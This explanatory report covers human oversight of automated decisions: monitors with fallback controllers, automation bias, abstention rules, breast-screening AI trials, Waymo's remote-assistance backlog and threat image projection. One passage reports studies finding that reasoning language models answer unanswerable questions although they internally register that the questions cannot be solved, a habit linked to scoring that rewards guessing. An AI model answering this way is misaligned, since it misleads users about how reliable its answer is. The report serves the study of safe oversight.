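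The switch has to happen before the system reaches the safety boundary. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs v²/2a, or 40 metres, to stop if a simple, brake-only controller slows it at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks the distance to a stationary obstacle every tenth of a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller at any check where the obstacle is less than 42 metres away, plus a margin for slow brakes and measurement errors. A larger margin is safer, but it makes the car brake unnecessarily more often.

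This design suits machine-learned controllers because engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller can keep the car safe whatever the neural network does, not that the network always steers correctly. Researchers have tried this design with neural networks that steer aircraft on the ground using camera images. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a similar component called a shield replaces actions that would break a safety rule.

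The proof gives little assurance if the monitor gets its information from the same source as the network. If both rely on one camera and glare hides the obstacle, the monitor calculates the wrong distance and never switches. A separate radar would make that less likely. Simple safeguards also have a good record. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* partly credits simple mechanical devices that engineers could be very sure of with preventing accidental nuclear detonations.

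The design also needs a boundary that a simple device can measure, such as distance to an obstacle, radiation dose, or the trading losses that might trigger a kill switch. A simple device can't check whether a program was right to call an X-ray normal, because a device that could would be able to do the program's job. Designers usually rely on a person for decisions of this kind.

### The person as a redundant channel

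Downer quotes a NASA engineer who described the astronaut in an Apollo capsule as "a redundant component". People are unusually versatile components. The crew of Apollo 13 got home partly by improvising repairs that no designer had planned. Whether a person adds much protection depends on how often that person errs in the cases the machine gets wrong:

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(person wrong, given that the machine is wrong)

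A radiologist who misses 3% of collapsed lungs overall may miss far more than 3% of those the program has missed.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had eighty students fly a series of simulated flights in which they had to follow a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events but failed to announce six of them. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events, while students with it missed 2.44, even though they knew that the aid was imperfect and the gauges were always right.

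The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. But they provided little protection against its failures, because their errors had come to depend on its errors.

Hiding the machine's answer until the person has decided removes this kind of dependence. The radiologist could read each scan first and see the program's reading afterwards. But that takes as long as working without the program, and it doesn't make their errors independent, because some scans are hard for everybody. Suppose that 2% of scans are hard, and that the program and the radiologist each miss a random half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each has an error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss one scan in 10,000. Instead, they both miss a quarter of the hard scans, which is one scan in 200. The students in Virginia and California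 had the same problem, even though they weren't allowed to copy each other.

Redundancy helps more when the checks use different information. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, which have different weaknesses. A doctor who examines the patient has evidence that an X-ray program lacks, but a radiologist who sees only the same image does not. Even then, independence is a matter of degree. Downer points out that severe turbulence or damp could disable both a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor.

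### Does a second person help?

When one person relies too much on a machine, a second may not catch what the first overlooks. Skitka tested 144 students on a similar task, where 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions about six others. On average, students missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number.

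A result like this cannot rule out a small benefit, but it is evidence against the two people's misses being independent. One person who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. An effect that large should have been visible in a study of this size.

However, the second student couldn't press the buttons and had 75 multiplication problems to do while watching the instruments. The experimenters intended the problems to resemble a co-pilot's other duties. By contrast, Downer describes US Navy navigation teams whose workload is light enough for members to monitor and help each other. Whether a second radiologist would do better than Skitka's students may depend on whether they have time to read the scan properly.

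In the same experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who learned specifically about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This goes against the earlier review's conclusion that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, though even these students followed over 40% of the wrong instructions.

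### Can more protection make a system less safe?

After the attacks of September 2001, many people called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire for three reasons. A guard may secretly work for the attackers and defeat the others from inside. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks. And guards may make less effort because they expect someone else to act, which Sagan calls social shirking. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* gives an example from 2007, when the US Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country by mistake. Nobody had checked the missiles properly because everyone assumed somebody else would.

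Bunn replied in the same journal that the result depends on how much each new guard weakens the others, and that nobody had public data on this. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he changed one assumption in Sagan's illustration of shirking. Both versions start with one guard who has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. Sagan subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's chance each time another joined, while Bunn reduced it by 15% of its current value. If n guards each have a chance e of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results:

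| Number of guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn's version seems more realistic, since it is hard to believe that six guards would achieve nothing. He also noted that guards who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight, and that a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. But even in his version, the third and fourth guards add little. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared failures. A simulation can show that these effects are possible without measuring how strong they are at a real site.

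In Skitka's study, two-person crews did about as well as one person. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a second human checker can waste money without being dangerous. Bunn proposed measuring the effect of redundancy at nuclear sites through exercises with mock attackers, although guards who know about an exercise may be more alert than usual. A hospital could similarly compare how many known errors one radiologist catches with how many two catch.

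Adding checkers may be the wrong place to start. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make systems safe. They mention the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. They prefer to remove the hazard or make the mistake impossible, for instance with plugs that fit only the right socket. The rule that sends every child's X-ray straight to a radiologist works this way, and it costs less than a second checker.

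## When should a machine hand a case to a person?

A rule that sends every child's X-ray to a radiologist is easy to apply, because anyone can tell in advance which scans it covers. But many of a program's errors occur on scans that don't belong to such an easily identified group. To refer those scans to a radiologist, the program has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong on each one, and its designers have to decide how much risk justifies a referral.

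### A rule for abstention

Suppose that a wrong decision costs L, whoever makes it, and that passing a case to a person costs c, which covers the person's time and any harm from the delay. If the machine decides, the expected cost is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by L. If it refers the case, the expected cost is the chance that the person is wrong multiplied by L, plus c. The machine should therefore refer a case when

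P(machine wrong) × L > P(person wrong) × L + c

or, dividing by L and rearranging, when

P(machine wrong) − P(person wrong) > c / L

The machine's and the person's probabilities of error are specific to the case at hand, not averages across cases. Referring a case that the machine will probably get wrong is a waste if the person would probably get it wrong too.

Chow's rule of 1970, the classic version, assumes that the person never errs. P(person wrong) is then zero, so the machine refers a case whenever its own chance of error exceeds c / L. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two possible answers, with L set to 1. The program answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, "no" if it is below c, and abstains in between. With c at 0.2, it abstains between 20% and 80%. If c is above 0.5, it never abstains, because the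 more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time. The cost of referral can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A hospital might set it higher at night, when only one radiologist is on duty.

Suppose a hospital gives the X-ray program 1,000 scans of five kinds. A referral takes two minutes of a radiologist's time, and a wrong reading does as much harm as losing 100 minutes. The 100-minute figure is far too low for a missed tumour, but it keeps the numbers small. The table gives referral time and harm in minutes per scan.

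| Kind of scan | Number | Program wrong | Radiologist wrong | Cost if program decides | Cost if referred | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 2.5 | Program |
| Slightly blurred | 100 | 3% | 2% | 3 | 4 | Program |
| Faint shadow | 50 | 10% | 4% | 10 | 6 | Radiologist |
| Old surgical implant | 30 | 20% | 3% | 20 | 5 | Radiologist |
| Much too dark | 20 | 30% | 30% | 30 | 32 | Program |

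Chow's rule would refer every scan on which the program's chance of error is above 2%, so the radiologist would get the blurred and dark scans as well. That would prevent one more error per 1,000 scans, at the price of another 240 minutes of reading. If a wrong reading cost 1,000 minutes, the full rule would refer the blurred scans too. But no value of L, however large, would make it refer the clear scans or the dark ones, because the radiologist is no better at them. (The sensible thing to do with a dark scan is to take it again, an option that the rule leaves out.)

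### Coverage against errors

Designers seldom know how likely a radiologist is to misread a particular scan. They usually have the program refer the scans on which its own chance of error seems highest, and then choose how many to refer. With the same 1,000 scans, the choice looks like this:

| Coverage | Program's error rate on the scans it decides | Program's errors | Radiologist's errors | All errors |
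|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1% | 20.8 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 0.9% | 8.8 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| 90% | 0.4% | 3.8 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

When coverage falls from 100% to 80%, the program's error rate falls to about a twentieth of its original level, while the errors that reach patients fall by less than half. A vendor could truthfully advertise the program's 0.1% error rate, but a hospital should ask for the errors that reach patients, shown in the last column. That figure also depends on how well people decide the cases they receive, which is a separate question for experiments.

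The best share of cases to refer to a person also changes with circumstances. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a curve that plots accuracy against the share referred, which designers can use to quickly find a new threshold when the burden of referral changes.

### How a program estimates its own chance of error

The simplest estimate is a calibrated probability. A program is calibrated if about 90% of the scans it gives a 90% chance of being normal are normal, and likewise for every other percentage. Designers check this on past cases and adjust the scores where they are off. The scores don't have to be right everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that when c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since the program answers either way. Large errors do matter, and *The Data Replication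 Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others in which such errors made Chow's rule perform poorly. Fumera's group suggested using several thresholds, related to the different classes.

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the list will contain the right answer. Suppose the designer sets aside 99 scans with known answers and, for each scan, subtracts from one the probability that the program gave to the right answer. For a 90% guarantee, the designer sorts the results from low to high and takes the 90th. If it is 0.7, the program will list every answer to which it gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the program gives a new scan a 95% probability of being "normal", the list has one answer and the program decides the case. If it gives 60% to "normal" and 40% to "abnormal", the list has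 both answers and the program refers the scan to a person. As long as new scans come from the same mix as the 99, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A list with both answers on it cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on the scans that the program decides itself. If it refers half the scans to a person, 20% of its own decisions could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

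Unlike the previous two methods, learning to defer takes account of who receives the case. It trains two models, together or in turn. A classifier makes decisions, and a rejector chooses who should decide. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), the rejector outputs zero to leave the case to the classifier, or the number of a particular expert. If the training data include each radiologist's readings of past scans and the right answers, the rejector can learn that one of them is good at collapsed lungs and poor at early tumours. In effect, it estimates both sides of the abstention rule. The method also limits each expert's workload, because otherwise the rejector might send everything to the best radiologist.

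*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) criticises an earlier method that trained the classifier without considering the expert and only afterwards compared how uncertain the two were. Taking the expert into account during training lets the classifier adapt, for instance by getting better at the cases the expert finds hard. However, a rejector trained on one radiologist's habits may misjudge when to defer to her replacement.

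### What happens on unfamiliar cases

All these methods rely on past cases. Designers calibrate a score on a particular set of scans, and it may not be accurate for others. The conformal guarantee no longer holds when the mix of scans changes. For a kind of scan that neither the machine nor the person has seen, there is no data on how well either performs for a rejector to use.

Google's mammography program is an example of this. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it silently at two NHS screening services in London in 2023. They had used data from 2016 to set the score above which it would recall a woman for further tests. At one service it would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. After about two weeks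 the researchers reset the threshold, which lowered the program's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

The program still ranked scans from least to most suspicious as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer meant what it had in 2016. In older data from five services, the researchers had already seen recall rates of 10.9% on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% on its older one. This is much like the imagined case of the portable X-ray machine.

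This failure was fairly easy to spot because a hospital can count recalls immediately. If the scores had drifted the other way, the program would have called too many scans normal, and the evidence would have been cancers found months or years later. Even the recall rate varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues warn drift is hard to detect. Abstention therefore works best on weaknesses that already appear in the data used to set the threshold, and helps much less with unknown ones.

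### Language models that answer anyway

A program may also give an answer even though it has computed something that should make it abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem in steps) show internal signs of whether a problem can be solved, but their answers often don't indicate when it can't.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Larger models were hardly any better at declining to answer. Training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. Carefully written instructions helped, but the researchers did not think that instructions could fix the underlying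 problem. Both studies date from mid-2025, and the leading models have changed several times since, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

One likely reason is how developers score answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is 75% when k is 3. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty for errors built into training.

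When a chatbot abstains, it usually hands the question back to the person who asked it, who presumably didn't know the answer. That person is seldom the expert that learning to defer assumes will receive the case, but abstaining still helps if it sends them to a better source or stops them from acting on a wrong answer.

### Breast screening

The best field evidence on abstention comes from breast screening, where very few women have cancer and, in much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system called decision referral on past German scans. A program gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It labels the scan normal if the score is below a low threshold and warns of cancer if the score is above a high one. A radiologist decides the cases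 in between without seeing the program's score.

The table gives results for two screening sites whose scans the developers had not used in training. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The four referral rows differ only in the low threshold.

| Who decides | Scans the program correctly clears | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
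| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Program alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Decision referral | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Decision referral | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

The program alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but most of the combinations beat the radiologist on both because the program was better than radiologists on scans where its score was extreme. No row is best for every screening programme, because when the program cleared fewer scans, the system found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. False alarms rose because radiologists give them too.

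These results are simulated, and Vara, the company that makes the program, paid for the study. The researchers assumed that radiologists would accept every confident prediction. They also counted only cancers that screening had found at the time, so the test excluded any cancer that both radiologists had missed.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the system in use. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The program tagged 56.7% of scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. It also had a "safety net" that marked the worrying spot on a very suspicious scan only after the radiologist had called the scan unsuspicious, so the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the program's.

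Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women either way. The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The study's main weakness is that it did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the program, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to their old software for the rest. The researchers adjusted their analysis to correct for this. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported benefit depends on the correction being right. Several of the researchers also worked for Vara.

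PRAIM gives a rough idea of how many cancers radiologists find by reviewing the clear cases. Among 154,891 scans tagged normal in the group with the program, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Across the whole group, they found one cancer for every seven recalls. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, a single radiologist would need about 1,700 hours to read all the tagged scans, or 84 hours per cancer found. Whether that is worth it depends on L, and patients may well want a health service to spend 84 hours to find one cancer. Radiologists may also have missed some cancers in the tagged scans, since they read them faster than the others.

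The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the program, while recalls would have fallen by 15% and readings by 56.7%. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a later Spanish trial of this arrangement, in which 31,301 women's scans went through both standard double reading and a process where nobody read the scans that the program classed as low risk. The new process cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed, whereas the German researchers had calculated that they would fall. The extra examinations would have used some of the reading time saved and needlessly alarmed some healthy women.

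Sweden's MASAI trial used the program to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with a risk score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the program's findings. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading, which makes MASAI much stronger evidence than PRAIM. An expert panel's review, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that radiologists using the program detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

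Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed anyone, so the number of interval cancers is a better test than the number detected. Interval cancers are those found after a normal result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial showed that the program did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it reduced them. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which is true of the count but is a stronger claim than the statistics support.

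Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. Most of the increase comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%. The value of the result therefore depends on how important those extra cancers are. The European panel thinks they are important because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

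In MASAI, the machine never decided a case alone, and radiologists still did 44% less reading. A hospital that doubts its program's "normal" results can therefore reduce its radiologists' work considerably and still have a radiologist read every scan.

### Unequal errors among the cases a machine keeps

Abstention can lower the overall error rate and still widen the gap between groups of people. Suppose a program decides 1,000 scans from a large group of patients and gets 50 wrong (5%), and decides 100 from a small group and gets 8 wrong (8%). It then starts referring the scans it is least certain about, a tenth of each group's, to a person. In the large group, the program had low confidence in most of the scans it got wrong, so the referrals remove 40 of the 50 errors, and the error rate falls to 10 in 900, or 1.1%. In the small group, the program had few examples to learn from and is often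 confidently wrong, so the referrals remove only one of the eight errors, leaving 7 in 90, or 7.8%. The overall error rate has fallen from 5.3% to 1.7%, but the ratio of the small group's error rate to the large group's has risen from 1.6 to 7.

This does not have to happen. In the German simulation, the program alone found a significantly smaller share of cancers than radiologists did in several clinical subgroups, but Leibig and colleagues found no such loss with decision referral. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences between ethnic groups or between richer and poorer areas. But some of their groups contained too few cancers for the test to be informative, and a program is most likely to be confidently wrong in these small groups. To find out whether some groups are served worse, a designer has to measure each group's errors among the cases the machine keeps, because an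 improved overall figure can hide them.

### Operating limits on the road

Automated driving systems combine abstention with operating limits, which engineers call the operational design domain. The limits might specify motorways, daylight and a maximum speed. At SAE's level 3, the car drives itself within its limits and alerts the driver to take over when it is about to leave them or cannot cope. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If the car can't continue, it must bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, for example by stopping at the side of the road.

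A takeover request differs from an ordinary referral because the car keeps moving while the driver gets ready. A radiologist can review a doubtful scan later in the day, but a driver who has been reading has only a few seconds to understand the traffic around the car. This is one reason some engineers oppose partial automation altogether.

Limits such as road type and speed are easier to enforce than a threshold on uncertainty, because the car can check them with a map or a speedometer. The minimal-risk stop is harder to get right, because it assumes a stopped car is safe, which depends on where the car stops and how many others stop at the same time.

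### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from a person at a remote site that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some waited in the road, adding to the congestion.

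The city described a more serious disruption. According to a report by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, on a public hearing in March 2026, over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

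A referral point can fail quickly when requests surge. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 operators take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute, and on a normal day they receive ten a minute. Then the traffic lights fail, 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes, and half of them ask for confirmation. The operators now receive 80 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

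In the abstention rule, c had risen sharply, because a confirmation that normally takes a few seconds now took many minutes while the car blocked a junction. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for this, so the cars kept sending requests that were no longer worth the delay. The same power cut also made every car uncertain at once, which is a common-cause failure. A company that plans its staffing as if cars ask for help independently will have far too few people on such a day.

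Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so the problem was not only their number. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants deal with each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure".

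Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", which means with fewer requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

Fewer referrals make sense if the cars are nearly always right at dark signals. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence of that, but Waymo doesn't say how many a person had confirmed, so the record has the same weakness as the Therac-25's. Waymo could measure how well the cars do on their own by comparing what each car was about to do with what the operator told it to do. It could also keep the requests and have cars pull over before the junction to wait for an answer when the queue is long.

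## Do planted errors, planned outages and enforced practice keep people checking?

When a machine refers its doubtful cases to people, they still supervise the ones it is confident about. Errors are rare among those, so people seldom find one and may stop looking. Some organisations respond by making failures more common on purpose, planting errors for people to find, switching a system off from time to time, or having people do the work by hand. Airports were already trying planted tests in the 1990s.

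### Fake weapons in real bags

Airport security screeners examine X-ray images of passengers' bags and hardly ever see a bomb. With threat image projection (TIP), software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real bag. It does this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button. If the item was a fake, the system immediately reveals this, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If there was no fake, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who doesn't react in time gets a message about the missed fake (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

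The system also records each screener's score, the share of fakes caught. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

TIP plants targets, not a machine's mistakes. The X-ray machines that Buser and colleagues studied did not detect explosives automatically, so screeners had no advice to rely on too much. A hospital that showed radiologists wrong readings from the X-ray program would also test whether they overrule a machine. The airport evidence is therefore more relevant to searching for rare things than to over-reliance.

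### Why people miss what they rarely see

TIP has two main purposes. One is to give screeners feedback, since someone who lets a real gun through will probably never hear about it. The other is to make targets less rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited by Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as large a share of the targets when these appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%.

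The usual explanation is a shift in threshold. Suppose a screener forms an impression of how suspicious each bag looks and stops every bag above a certain level. If weapons hardly ever appear, the screener raises that level, and then stops fewer harmless bags but also misses more weapons. Researchers distinguish this threshold from sensitivity, which is how well the screener can tell weapons from harmless objects. The standard measure of sensitivity is

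d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A screener who catches 70% of weapons and stops 5% of harmless bags has a d′ of 0.52 + 1.64, or about 2.17. With a lower threshold, the same screener could catch 85% of weapons, but would stop 13% of harmless bags, and d′ would still be 2.17.

For baggage, the share of harmless bags stopped is probably higher. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that d′ assumes an equal spread of impressions for bags with and without weapons, while studies of baggage screening find a wider spread for bags with weapons. With the ratio of spreads those studies suggest, the screener would have to stop about 21% of harmless bags to catch 85% of weapons.

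Planted targets clearly lower people's threshold for reporting a target, but the evidence that they improve sensitivity is mixed. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people searched 1,000 bag images, 2% of which contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted the search. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and people received feedback on the burst images. Outside the bursts, people missed no larger a share of targets than during them, but they also raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts helped people find rare targets. Two later studies, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who look for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

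Chen and Howe hoped planted tumours could replace the second reader in breast screening. Their volunteers, who were young adults, searched noisy images for fuzzy discs that stood in for tumours. Either two people viewed each image, or one person did and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. The planted targets increased both hits and false alarms, but people's ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. But they compared planted targets with double reading, so their result doesn't show whether planted targets would help someone who works without a second reader.

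These experiments also used far more planted targets than airports do. In the laboratory, people miss many targets when targets appear only 2% of the time. TIP raises the share of bags with a visible weapon from almost nothing to between 1% and 4%, so weapons are still rare enough for this to be a problem. Any benefit may come mostly from the feedback and from screeners knowing that their performance is being recorded. But feedback may not be enough. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, does not support it as a remedy for missing rare fakes.

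### Better measurement or better detection?

In 1996, Cormier and Fobes wrote *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* for the US aviation regulator. They asked whether threat image projection (TIP) improves screeners' detection of bombs and, separately, whether it can be used to monitor individual screeners, but they had no results yet. Later evidence is much stronger for monitoring than for improved detection.

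Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these fakes (TIP scores) with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items. A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item. For an average screener, that would mean catching about 85% instead of 79%.

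The scores seem to measure something real, but they are imprecise for individuals. A screener who catches 80% of fakes in the long run could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a set of 100 by chance. When a score has consequences for someone, experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. A reliability of 1 would mean that none of the difference between screeners is due to chance. Buser and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.8 takes about 214 fakes per screener, and reaching 0.9 takes about 481. The average screener saw 345 in six months.

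None of this shows that TIP makes screeners better at finding real weapons, because every screener in the study worked with TIP and there was no comparison group. Their scores rose over the four years, perhaps because their skills improved. But they could also have learned to recognise the stored images, since the airport may have replaced as few as a tenth of them each year.

Some fakes are also easy to recognise because they look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. When the software put the weapon in a bag, 8% of images looked unrealistic, compared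 with 65% when it put the weapon among loose items in a tray.

Screeners who learn to look for such flaws may become good at finding fakes but no better at finding real weapons. In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. Weapons lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but weapons that seemed to pass through objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7%, so the flaws inflate scores only slightly. The experiment didn't test whether looking for flaws makes screeners miss real weapons, which have none.

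### Meeting failures in training

Experiments in which an aid fails give better evidence on automated advice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The students supervised the simulated life-support system used in the experiments by Manzey's group described earlier, with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults.

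The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly in training. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled 11 faults correctly, missed two and misdiagnosed the last one.

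| What students did in the test | Only warned of failures | Had met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the fault at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the fault at the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm appear to represent 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. With so few students, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, though a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Students who had experienced failures also checked more readings when no alarm was sounding, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

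By the second missed alarm, the gap between the two groups had almost gone. The students who had only heard a warning had now experienced a failure themselves, and that seems to have taught them as much as the training had taught the others. In a hospital or a cockpit, the first real failure may hurt somebody, so training with failures is useful mainly because it lets people learn from them safely.

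The training didn't change how students handled wrong diagnoses. They had seen the aid miss faults but never misdiagnose one, and they continued to trust its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same group, from 2006, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but they didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, students learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail.

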